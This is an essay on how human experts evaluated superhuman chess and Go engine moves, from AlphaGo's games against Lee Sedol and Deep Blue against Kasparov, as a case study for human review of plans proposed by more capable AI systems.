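# What superhuman game play shows about humans evaluating moves they could not find

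## What does it mean to evaluate a move you could not have found?

Computer programs have for years beaten the best human players at chess and Go. People who study with these programs regularly see moves they would not have found themselves, and have to decide what to make of them. Their experience bears on whether people who approve or reject an AI system's plans can judge plans that go beyond their own ability. An engineer who approves changes to a computer network can judge them easily while she is better at the work than the system proposing them. Once the system is better than she is, it is unclear how much her approval tells us about whether a change is good.

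In such an arrangement, a planner finds a proposal and a reviewer checks how good it is. Human review relies on the hope that checking takes less skill than finding, as it does in some everyday tasks. Anyone can test whether a key opens a lock, though few people could cut the key. But testing whether a lock will keep out every burglar takes more skill than installing it, and researchers dispute how often checking is easier. A reviewer can err by approving a bad proposal or by rejecting a good one.

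Chess and Go are among the few fields where we can cleanly study how people evaluate moves they could not have found. The program plays better than any human, the people reviewing its moves have often spent their lives on the game, and the rules determine who won. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalls that Go has long served as a proving ground for AI because of its complexity. Plans outside games rarely have fixed rules and an undisputed score, so chess and Go test human checking under unusually favorable conditions.

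### The games and the programs

A position is the arrangement of pieces on the board, together with whose turn it is. In chess, each side tries to trap the other's king. In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. If each side makes two moves, chess allows roughly 1.5 million sequences (35^4) and Go allows 3.9 billion (250^4). Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page on its Go program of that name, gives the number of possible Go boards as 10^170, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

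An engine is a program that plays one of these games and evaluates positions in it. Before choosing a move, it searches through sequences of possible moves and replies. No engine can follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it needs a way to choose which moves to examine and a way to score the positions where the search stops.

AlphaGo used two neural networks for this, programs that learned their behaviour through training instead of following hand-written rules. The policy network proposed likely next moves, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, the policy network reduced the roughly 250 legal moves to a handful of plausible ones. The search then roughly followed those moves, the plausible replies to them, and so on, while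 the value network helped to score the resulting positions. From the moves it had kept, AlphaGo chose the one that Hassabis describes as most likely to lead to a win. Stockfish, a free chess engine that anyone can run at home, also uses a neural network to score positions, but it has no policy network and instead examines far more positions.

An engine often outputs a win probability, its estimate of its chance of winning from a position, which makes moves easy to compare. If the win probability is 62% after the engine's preferred move and 55% after the move a human wanted to play, the human's move is seven percentage points worse by the engine's estimate. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the 62% reflects the engine's uncertainty about the outcome. The estimate also comes from the same program that proposed the move, so a reviewer who accepts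 the move because of the 62% has not checked it independently.

### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the two players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the usual formula, a player who is ahead by d rating points should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

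points per game. Equal players get 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91.

Magnus Carlsen led the international chess federation's list with 2804 points in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were only 12 rating points behind him, a difference that amounts to less than two extra points in a hundred games. By comparison, CEGT, a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 on a single processor, which placed it only fourth on the list that Schüle (2026) announced in *CEGT* in February. In September the Stockfish project released version 19, which gained up to 44 points over version 18 in the project's own tests (Stockfish, 2026).

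Taken at face value, the gap between Stockfish 18 and Carlsen is 808 points. The formula predicts that Carlsen would score slightly less than one point in a hundred games, or about two draws and 98 losses. The same gap separates Carlsen from a good club player rated just under 2000.

Subtracting one rating from the other gives only a rough measure of the gap, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 300 points to every engine on a list would leave the predictions for games between those engines unchanged, so the list by itself cannot fix where its numbers should sit relative to human ratings. Only games between the two pools could do that, and top humans now play hardly any serious games against top engines. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* cautions that engine ratings are based purely on games between computers.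 The playing conditions also differ, since the engines on the CEGT list had ten minutes each plus five seconds a move, while the classical games behind Carlsen's rating last for hours.

Ratings differ even between lists made up entirely of engines. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman compared CEGT's list with that of CCRL, another testing group, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* He says the two roughly match around 3500 but diverge at lower ratings. For engines about as strong as a good human amateur, CCRL's ratings are some 200 to 250 points higher, which he attributes to the statistical software each group uses. Ratings also depend on the form of the game. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess with a shuffled starting position and at 4093 in another. Neither variant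 is standard chess, so these ratings can't be compared with Carlsen's 2804.

None of this casts doubt on whether engines are stronger than Carlsen. Even if the engine list's ratings were 300 points too high, he would still be about 500 rating points behind and could expect to score around five points in a hundred games.

The plainest evidence for Go comes from matches. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned without any human games. Hassabis calls it "arguably the strongest player in history", though he is judging his own company's program.

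### Five ways to judge a move

Evaluating a move can mean at least five different things, and someone may be good at one of them and very bad at another. "Can people evaluate a superhuman move?" is therefore several questions. A small invented position, built on a trick that chess manuals teach, is enough to tell them apart.

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. White has a king on h2 and three pawns side by side on a5, b5 and c5. Black has a king on h4 and three pawns on a7, b7 and c7, with one empty row between the two sets of pawns. A pawn moves straight ahead and captures one square diagonally forward. A pawn that reaches the far edge of the board can become a queen, the most powerful piece, and here a new queen wins the game. With White to move, an engine proposes pushing the middle pawn to b6, where the pawn on a7 or the pawn on c7 can take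 it.

**Judging the move on sight** means evaluating it within seconds from how the position looks. A beginner sees a pawn given away for nothing and calls it a mistake, while an experienced player recognises the pattern and approves. Both rely on positions they have seen before rather than on calculation. Commentators also judge live games this way, which is why some of them thought AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was an error.

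**Judging it after study** means the same beginner gets ten minutes and a board on which to move the pieces. Suppose Black takes with the pawn from a7. White pushes the c-pawn to c6, offering a second pawn, and Black takes it with the pawn from b7. Nothing now blocks White's last pawn, on a5, or guards the squares ahead of it, so it runs to a8 and becomes a queen on White's fifth move. If Black takes with the pawn from c7 instead, the same plan works in mirror image and White's c-pawn gets through. If Black declines either capture, a White pawn captures on the seventh row and becomes a queen a move later. Black's king is too far away to interfere. After checking these lines, the beginner can be sure that the move wins, even though they could not have found it.

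Study works so well here because the tree of possibilities is small and every branch ends in something a beginner can recognise. Neither is true in the middle of an ordinary game. Two moves by each side produce those 1.5 million sequences, and most of them end in another position with no obvious winner, which the reviewer has to judge on sight. So study replaces one difficult judgement with several others, which helps only if the new ones are easier.

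**Judging it after an explanation** gives the evaluator outside help. Someone tells the beginner, "Whichever way Black captures, one of the three pawns gets through." The beginner now knows which lines to check and what to look for in them, and needs one minute instead of ten. If Black's king were on d8 instead of h4, with everything else unchanged, the explanation would sound just as good but be false. Black would capture two pawns as before, and when the last one ran up the a-file, the king would catch it by going to c8 and then b7. White would have thrown away three pawns. An explanation makes a sound move quicker to check, but it can also make an unsound one easier to believe, so a reviewer still has to go through the lines to tell which it is.

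**Judging the move after the game has ended** brings in the result. If White pushed the pawn and won, the move looks good. That verdict is correct with Black's king on h4 but may be wrong with the king on d8. If Black takes both pawns and then, short of time, steps the wrong way to e7, White gets a queen and wins despite having played a move that should have lost. One game follows a single path through the tree, including any blunders the players made. Results are still evidence, especially when they come from many games, but they arrive too late for a reviewer who has to approve the move before anyone plays it.

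**Judging the player instead of the move** requires no knowledge of chess. The engine's Elo rating is several hundred points above that of the world's best human, so its pawn push is probably right. The rating gap justifies this verdict, which is often the most accurate one a weak player can reach. But the verdict would be the same for any other move the engine proposed, including a rare bad one. Similarly, a reviewer who says she has approved a plan may have judged the planner's record rather than the plan.

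A made-up example shows why a reviewer is tempted to rely only on the engine's record. Suppose an engine proposes 1,000 moves, ten of them faulty, and the reviewer judges both sound and faulty moves correctly 90% of the time. She objects to nine of the faulty moves and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so 99 of her 108 objections are wrong. After a few weeks of this she may well stop objecting, and then all ten faulty moves go through. Whether she should keep objecting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong objection leads only to a slightly weaker move while a missed fault loses the game, catching nine faults can be worth making 99 wrong objections.

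## How did experts judge superhuman moves when they first saw them?

AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 left a full record of experts judging a player that turned out to be stronger than they were. Professionals, most of them ranked 9-dan, the highest rank in professional Go, commented live on video. They usually had a minute or more for each move and a demonstration board for trying variations, so their verdicts fall between judging on sight and judging after study. At the start they had little reason to defer to the program. Google wrote after the match that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team.

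We can compare these live verdicts with two later reviews. In September 2016, the European champion Fan Hui went through all five games with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two 9-dan professionals, as Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*. The group relied partly on the assessments that AlphaGo had produced during play. Some years later, free engines stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 let anyone re-examine the games at home. KataGo, one of the strongest of these engines, provides a second opinion that doesn't depend on AlphaGo's own assessments.

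### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2 and soon departed from professional habit. Kierulf (2016) points out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that at move 13 it left the bottom of the board without first making the extension professionals always make there. At move 15 it forced an exchange that they usually save for much later. Move 37, a shoulder hit, was a bigger departure. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this to stones on the third line from the edge, but Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Pressing there lets the opponent keep more territory along the side than professionals liked to give away.

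Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking he had been given the wrong point. He told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise" and that he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too. One player in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* mentioned comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move and rated it as the work of a middling professional. He thought they probably meant this one. Fan Hui, who was in Seoul for the match, told Cade Metz of Wired that it was not a human move and that it was beautiful.

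*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play the move. Professionals know best what professionals play, so we can trust them on that. That doesn't settle whether the move was bad, and some of them seem to have judged that from habit alone. A more careful member of the same forum thread recalled that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional known for building in the centre, had pressed opponents down from even higher lines, and guessed that Takemiya would approve of the move.

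Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, a tenth of his two hours for the whole game. Dean quotes him as saying later that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, and that this move convinced him it was creative. His long think shows that he found the position difficult, but not what he concluded about the move. KataGo's main developer says his reply was good. Lee could reply well without deciding whether AlphaGo's move was good, because a player only has to find a decent continuation from the current position.

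DeepMind's engineers then looked up the chance that a human would play the move, which Google put at 1 in 10,000. Redmond, who had spoken to the programmers, told the American Go E-Journal that the move lay at the edge of AlphaGo's search. He said it had scored poorly as a familiar pattern but became the first choice after AlphaGo searched the variations that followed. He added that he did not really understand the mechanics.

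The 1 in 10,000 figure measures only how unusual the move was, though people often cite it as a measure of the move's quality. Most moves that a strong human would play once in 10,000 games are terrible. Google gave the same figure for a move that Lee played two games later, and analysts have since judged the two moves quite differently.

KataGo's main developer reports that a recent version of its network puts about 25% of its preference on move 37 before any search. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so this figure reflects its own preference and can't be compared directly with AlphaGo's forecast of what a human would play. But a move that AlphaGo's search only just included is now among the first that a good engine searches.

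The same developer says that KataGo's evaluation of the position barely changes through move 37 and the two or three moves after it, and that both players had other moves that were about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a short review based on KataGo, found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So anyone who took move 37 for a mistake was wrong, since it was one of several good moves.

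The story people tell today gives move 37 too much credit. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a report on all five games, describes it as apparently the turning point of game 2. On the match's tenth anniversary in March 2026, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃”* that experts had first called the move a mistake and that it later proved to have decided the game. But the move can't have decided the game if the evaluation barely changed. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Move 37 probably owes much of its reputation to AlphaGo's win, because the strangest move of the game was an obvious candidate for the reason AlphaGo won.

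The essay allows that the move was a blow to Lee "in human terms". That may be true, and it may have hurt his play later in the game. But a move can unsettle an opponent just because it is strange, whether or not it is good.

### Who was winning game 2?

To judge a single move in the middle of a game, an expert first has to know roughly who is ahead. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Demis Hassabis said after game 2 that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was leading. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that in the first game, the experts commentating for the public were also unsure who was ahead some three hours into play, when Hassabis passed his phone to smiling Google executives.

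Four 9-dan professionals also disagreed about how Lee, playing White, lost game 2. Lee said he never felt he was leading. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then lost ground through a few slack moves. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes Lee made at the end, when he had only a minute for each move. A viewer of the American Go Association's stream reported that at about move 150 its commentator, Myungwan Kim, could name almost nothing Lee had done wrong. The British Go Association's report describes the game as very even throughout, but puts Lee more than ten points behind when he resigned.

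The DeepMind team, which had built AlphaGo, hesitated to believe the program's estimate of its chances of winning. Hassabis said at the press conference that the estimate rose throughout the second half of the game, but his colleagues were not very confident towards the end because the commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning. The team gave weight to the commentators' views even though AlphaGo was the stronger player.

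The estimate was right about the winner, but that alone is weak evidence for it. A program that always reported a 90% chance of winning would look just as good in any game it won. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raised this problem at the time, asking whom, besides AlphaGo, anyone could consult to verify the human opinions. In 2016 there was no stronger player to ask. Three days after game 2, AlphaGo's estimate was badly wrong.

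### Move 78 and the reply to it

Lee had lost the first three games and played White in the fourth. AlphaGo built a large framework in the centre and held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78 Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones. Redmond, commenting live, called the move "really brilliant" and said that it enabled Lee to win. A University of Toronto member who worked on AlphaGo said in an interview that Go professionals had named it "God's Touch" and that most people saw it as the turning point. Google estimated that the chance of anyone playing it had been 1 in 10,000.

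AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. Hassabis tweeted during the game that the program thought it was doing well until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) records his later clarification that "thought" meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. For eight moves, four by each side, the network put AlphaGo's chances above two in three, although the mistake had already ruined its position.

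The commentators were also slow to call AlphaGo's moves in game 4 mistakes. They had already watched it win three games with moves they would not have played. ZME Science (2016) reports that they noticed several unusual moves in game 4 that they would ordinarily have classed as mistakes, but held back because the earlier strange moves had worked. Some professionals had rejected a good move in game 2 because it looked wrong, whereas in game 4 professionals hesitated to condemn moves that looked wrong and were. Their knowledge of Go had hardly changed in the three days between those games, but their opinion of AlphaGo had, so they gave more weight to who had played a move and less to the move itself.

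Doubts about Lee's move arose the same day. In a forum thread titled *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a strong British amateur wrote that two professionals on the American commentary, Myungwan Kim and a colleague, couldn't find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. He was reluctant to believe this because he had heard that Gu Li called the move divine. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next morning Redmond had gone over the game carefully and become convinced that the brilliant move didn't work. It had won the game only because AlphaGo answered it wrongly, and Redmond was still trying to work out why with the DeepMind team.

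Black's correct reply was to threaten the wedging stone with capture from the other side. Later evidence mostly supports this:

- Wikipedia recounts that Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, said in June 2016 that a repaired version of the program answered move 78 properly and kept Black's advantage.
- AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo stays calm after the wedge and keeps a comfortable lead.
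- By 2018 a hobbyist had tried the position on Leela Zero, a free engine built on AlphaGo's design. The engine gave Black more than 80% before the wedge and never considered the wedge itself, even after examining about five million continuations. Once the wedge was on the board, it chose the same wrong reply as AlphaGo. When two copies of the engine played the game out from there, Black still won.

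Leela Zero made the same mistake as AlphaGo and missed the right reply. A strong amateur who looked at the result was disappointed, remarking that a good amateur could find the reply with some thinking time. Leela Zero was a separate program, but it shared AlphaGo's design. A second engine is a weaker check than it seems if it tends to miss the same moves as the first.

In a later post in the thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon withdrew his suggestion that Lee's move was a trick. He thought everyone agreed that it was at least the best move available, because it led to the most complicated position and was most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. I find this logic persuasive.

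In a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so the sensible choice is the one that is hardest to answer. According to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, Lee said that the machine had responded badly to an unexpected move. Move 78 fails against a perfect opponent, but it won the game against the AlphaGo of March 2016. Kyunghyang Shinmun still listed it as a divine move ten years later, without saying whether it was judging the move against perfect play or against that version of AlphaGo.

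### A group given away in game 5

AlphaGo played White in the last game. By move 26 Lee seemed to have taken a good deal of territory, yet according to Fan's commentary in *Game 5*, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 56%. Fan describes how Nie Weiping, a veteran Chinese professional, later tested this assessment. He imagined removing four white and four black stones that roughly cancelled each other out. Black's remaining stones were too close together to be efficient, so he agreed that White was better off. Fan notes that the comparison isn't exact, because the removed stones had done Black some good. But it let a human expert reach the same verdict without relying on AlphaGo's estimate.

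Professionals accepted move 40 even more readily. AlphaGo jumped into the open, loosely connecting its groups on both sides of the board. The professionals could not find this move, which Fan writes "surpassed our imagination", but by his account they all agreed it was right as soon as they saw it.

A fight then put a group of White's stones in danger. Many live commentators had already found a strong continuation for White, and if the group escaped, the game would be almost decided. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee answered, and the group died. After game 4, this looked like another collapse. Fan checked the data and found that the win probability had hardly changed.

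He also found at least part of the reason. The dead stones still carried threats, so White's next move, number 60, worked in another part of the board where it would have failed before. By move 68 AlphaGo's estimate was above 70%. It reached 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144.

Redmond also saw a mistake in this fight, but he named move 48. The British Go Association reports that he valued the error at only about five points and did not think it fatal. His verdict was measured and fairly good. Five points is twice the roughly two and a half points by which Lee trailed when he resigned, which helps explain why people thought AlphaGo had nearly lost the game through this mistake. But AlphaGo was built only to maximize its chance of winning, and the mistake reduced that chance little, if at all.

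Redmond found it difficult to say when AlphaGo was ahead or behind, and the British Go Association's report has Lee slightly ahead well into the game. Hassabis told the press conference that, according to the commentators, AlphaGo had made an early mistake and then caught up. By its own estimate, AlphaGo had not been behind.

A steady estimate can't by itself rule out that move 58 was a mistake, because two days earlier the value network had given AlphaGo a 70% chance of winning in a ruined position. Fan's analysis of move 60 and AlphaGo's eventual win provide further support for the move. But Fan also calls it foolish for anyone looking for the best move, and he thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game there.

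Lee was misjudging the position at the same time, which probably hurt his chances. Fan describes him as pleased with his gains while AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was already climbing past 70%. At move 79 Lee had to choose between pushing a weak group out into the centre and retreating to make it safe. Fan believes Lee would have pushed out nine times out of ten, and retreated here mainly because he felt he was ahead. AlphaGo's analysis rated the push higher, and the outcome would have remained uncertain after it.

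### Deep Blue and Kasparov in 1997

Nineteen years earlier, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov had made the opposite mistake and given a program too much credit. IBM's Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. Two incidents from the first two games have become almost as famous as move 37.

In game 1, Deep Blue was losing when it made a rook move with no obvious purpose. Kasparov won almost at once. That evening he and his helpers worked out that a more natural rook move would have lost to checkmate some twenty moves later, and they concluded that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead. Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, so it had picked one at random.

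Chess engines can't confirm Campbell's story, because they can show which moves lose in that position but not why Deep Blue picked one of them. We therefore depend on the account of someone who worked on the program. If he is right, Kasparov's team supplied a reason for a move that was made without one. Their chess analysis may still have been sound, because there could be a real reason to avoid the natural move even if it played no part in Deep Blue's choice.

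In game 2 Deep Blue played so well that Kasparov came to suspect human help, and he resigned after its 45th move. By the next day analysts had found that he could apparently have forced a draw by repeatedly checking White's king. Unlike the story of the bug, this claim can be tested by anyone who sets up the final position in Stockfish, which is far stronger than the programs used to analyse it in 1997.

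Kasparov could see the position and had the skill to study it. Resigning made sense only if he was sure that no defence existed, and his high opinion of Deep Blue by then may have discouraged him from looking for one. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that he played about 200 rating points below his usual form in the match, a drop that roughly halves a player's expected score against an equal opponent. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six games, but it suggests that facing a machine he couldn't understand harmed his play as well as his judgement of individual moves.

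### First and later verdicts

| Case | First verdict | The program's number | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2, move 37 (AlphaGo) | Astonishing, and to some a mistake | 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it | Good, with other moves about as good; did not decide the game |
| Game 2, middle of the game | Unclear who was leading | Increasingly confident of a win | AlphaGo won, but professionals disagreed about where Lee went wrong |
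| Game 4, move 78 (Lee) | Brilliant, even divine | 1 in 10,000 that anyone would play it | Fails against the right reply, but probably the best try |
| Game 4, move 79 (AlphaGo) | Commentators wary of calling AlphaGo's odd moves mistakes | About 70%, until it dived at move 87 | A mistake that lost the game |
| Game 5, move 58 (AlphaGo) | A blunder | Hardly changed | Missed a simpler win, but did little harm by AlphaGo's own estimate |
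| Deep Blue, game 1, rook move | Very deep calculation | None known | A bug, by a designer's account |
| Deep Blue, game 2, final position | Lost for Kasparov | None known | Apparently a draw |

The table can't show how often human experts' first verdicts are wrong, because people remember these cases for being surprising, and a case in which the experts were right straight away rarely surprises anyone. For example, the professionals recognised move 40 of game 5 as soon as they saw it, and hardly anyone outside Go has heard of it.

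AlphaGo played about 420 moves in games 2 to 5, and only three of them appear in the table. Many of the others must have looked normal to the commentators and been good. Some may have looked normal but been slightly bad, and those would have gone unrecorded because nobody objected to them and so had no reason to review them later. To estimate how often experts err, a researcher would have to pick engine moves at random, ask experts to judge them before seeing the engine's estimate, and compare their answers with those of a stronger engine of a different design. The researcher would count both the good moves that the experts rejected and the bad ones that they accepted.

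## Why do strong players misjudge a move that is in plain sight?

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and could list every legal move, so a professional who calls a good move a mistake is wrong about what follows from it. There are four common reasons. The benefit may come later than she can calculate. Her sense of what looks right comes from games between humans. She may care about the size of the win, while the engine is designed only to win. And in some positions, no amount of calculation leads to a clear answer.

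### The benefit comes too late to calculate

Players calculate by picturing a move, a reply, and an answer to that reply, ignoring moves that look pointless. Suppose a player is so good at ruling out moves that she considers only two at every turn. To check a move whose benefit appears after three more turns for each side, she has to go through 2^6 = 64 sequences, which takes about a minute at one sequence per second. If the benefit appears after ten turns for each side, there are 2^20 sequences, or about a million, and checking them would take about 12 days nonstop. In practice she stops early and guesses who is ahead. If the move gives something up at once and brings a gain later, she is likely to stop while she can see only the loss.

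In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan describes a move of this kind from a game that AlphaGo played against itself. Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang changed their verdict on the move, White's 136, each time they looked further. At first it seemed to give points away. After several hours of study, with AlphaGo's forecast of the next 69 moves, they found that it took away a good option that Black would otherwise have had several moves into one variation. Then Zhou noticed another move for Black in the same variation, which left three white stones with no escape. The group could find no way to save the stones, but then realized that White might be ahead even without them, and this turned out to be true.

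### Patterns from human games

Strong players calculate much less than outsiders think, because they recognise so much at a glance. William Chase and Herbert Simon studied this in *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. On middlegame positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed roughly 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage came from knowing thousands of groupings that occur in real games, not from a better memory for pieces in general. The sample was tiny, but later studies confirmed the large gap on real positions, and also found that masters have a small advantage on random ones.

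Those groupings come from games that people have played, so they are a poor guide to moves that people don't play. Go players learn early not to let an opponent bend around the front of two of their stones. In the same self-play game, White ignored this danger at move 34 and invaded elsewhere. Fan writes that nobody would find such a move in a game between professionals. He worked out that bending around the stones would gain Black less than he had expected. Zhou still insisted that he would have defended. Fan also admits that professionals sometimes reject a move because they are afraid of ridicule.

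A familiar pattern can also keep a player from seeing a better move, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested it in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008) by asking chess players for the shortest win in a position with two solutions, a famous five-move pattern known as the smothered mate and a less familiar mate in three. Many experts found the smothered mate but missed the shorter one. Players who received a version in which the smothered mate didn't work found the shorter solution much more easily. The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to that of players about 600 Elo points, or three standard deviations, weaker. The very best players were the least affected. When the same researchers tracked players' eyes in a companion study, the players said they were searching for a better solution but kept looking at the squares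 that mattered for the one they already had.

These experiments studied how players find a move. A reviewer who is shown the mate in three doesn't have to find it, but she still has to decide which replies to examine. Her attention may drift back to the familiar ones in the same way, though the experiments didn't test this.

Patterns can also help players check a move. Go players use a method called tewari, reordering the moves that led to a position until it looks like the result of more ordinary play. Fan applied it to White's strange move 20. If Black answered by defending the corner, the position was the same as if White had made a common approach and Black had replied with two moves in the wrong direction. So the strange move worked well against the most natural reply. The three professionals still reached no definite conclusion about it, because Black had other replies.

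### Winning by a little or by a lot

AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, while its commentators often counted points. The two can point to different moves.

Suppose a Go player is 10.5 points ahead near the end of the game, and one of her groups is not quite safe. If she ignores the group and takes the biggest points left on the board, she wins by 10.5 points in 88 games out of 100. In the other 12, the group dies and she loses by 20.5. If she protects the group instead, she gives up seven points but always wins by 3.5.

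| | Average margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Take the points | 0.88 × 10.5 − 0.12 × 20.5 = 6.8 | 88% |
| Protect the group | 3.5 | 100% |

A win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50, so the safe move is better, but someone who counts points will call it a seven-point mistake.

Human professionals also play safe when they are ahead, but they tend to want a bigger lead, which is sensible for someone who can't be sure that 3.5 points will be enough to win. The program's choice of the safe move is only as good as its estimate that the move always wins, and AlphaGo's estimates were sometimes badly wrong.

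This is the easiest of the four reasons to correct, because a reviewer can learn what the program is designed to do without getting better at Go. But a reviewer who has learned this can no longer object to a move just because it loses points, and some moves that lose points are mistakes. At move 126 of the self-play game, White gave up territory for no gain that the professionals could see. Fan suggests that AlphaGo may favor simple positions, but he still calls the move a mistake. AlphaGo's win probabilities support his judgment, since they gave White a 44% chance of winning at move 106 and 47% at move 133, so White had no lead to protect.

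### Sharp and smooth positions

Go players call a position sharp when a few exact sequences decide it and a single mistake can lose the game. In a smooth position, many moves are playable and differ only slightly in quality. People can often check a surprising move in a sharp position because the calculation ends in a result they can recognise.

Take a chess position in which White has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on f7. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White can force checkmate in three moves:

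1. White's knight jumps to h6. The knight now attacks the king, and so does the queen behind it, so Black has to move the king. If it goes to f8, the queen gives checkmate on f7. Otherwise it goes to h8.
2. White puts the queen on g8, right next to the king. The king can't take it because the knight protects it, so Black's rook has to.
3. The rook and the two pawns now block every square around their own king. The knight jumps back to f7 and gives checkmate.

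These are the last three moves of the smothered mate. White gives away the queen, which looks absurd, but there are only two lines to check and both end in checkmate. As with the pawn push to b6, a beginner who could not find the idea can still confirm that it works.

Now suppose White gives up a rook for a knight in the middle of a game to damage the pawns in front of Black's king. Chess players value a rook at about five pawns and a knight at about three, so White is down the equivalent of about two pawns. Black has no forced reply. The reviewer can follow a line for ten moves and find that White is still two pawns down and Black's king is still exposed, which leaves her with the original question of whether the exposed king is worth two pawns.

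Move 37 was a smooth move in this sense. KataGo's main developer says that the sequences after it are not especially complicated. He says the hard part is judging whether the results will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he doubts that anyone, including an engine, could settle that by brute calculation. He also says that Go engines are strongest in smooth positions, where no human outplays them, and weakest in sharp ones, where professionals still occasionally calculate better. If he is right, people can best check a Go engine in sharp positions, where its lead over them is smallest and they need its help least. Chess is different because chess engines are also far better than people at sharp calculation.

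Experts can feel very sure of their judgment in smooth positions. Some 80 moves into the self-play game, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang called it "totally one-sided" in White's favour. When Fan told them that AlphaGo gave White a 51.5% chance of winning, both sighed and said that professionals often feel certain of a huge advantage that then disappears after a few soft moves. By move 106, AlphaGo's estimate favoured Black. White eventually won, so we can't tell from the result alone who had judged the position better.

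### Queen against rook

In most of these cases, the best check on a human's verdict is an engine's, which can also be wrong. Chess endgames with only a few pieces are an exception, because tablebases give the true result. To build a tablebase, a program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks those that are checkmate. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force checkmate, until it has found every win. The remaining positions are draws.

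King and queen against king and rook was one of the first endgames that programmers solved this way. Chess writers had known since the 18th century that the queen nearly always wins, and they thought the win was fairly easy. The tablebase showed that capturing the rook or giving checkmate can take up to 31 perfect moves. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne accepted a challenge to win with the queen against Belle, a Bell Laboratories program that defended using the tablebase. He had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

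Browne started from one of the hardest positions, a win in 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win in time and conceded a draw. He studied the endgame for a few weeks and tried again from a different position. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last move allowed. In *Browne v Belle*, the blogger DavidMMIX dates this win to 1978 and points out that Browne repeats a single idea throughout the last 16 moves, reaching positions where Black would be fine if Black didn't have to move.

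Browne could see all four pieces on the board, but part of his trouble was that the right moves look wrong. To break one of the main defences, White has to pull the queen back from a square where it seems to dominate the board. The endgame specialist John Nunn thinks that even a strong player has to know this method in advance. Black's best defence often looks wrong too, because it involves moving the rook far from the king it is supposed to protect. The endgame still causes trouble. In a 2006 game between the grandmasters Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, the player with the queen missed a win at move 111 and drew.

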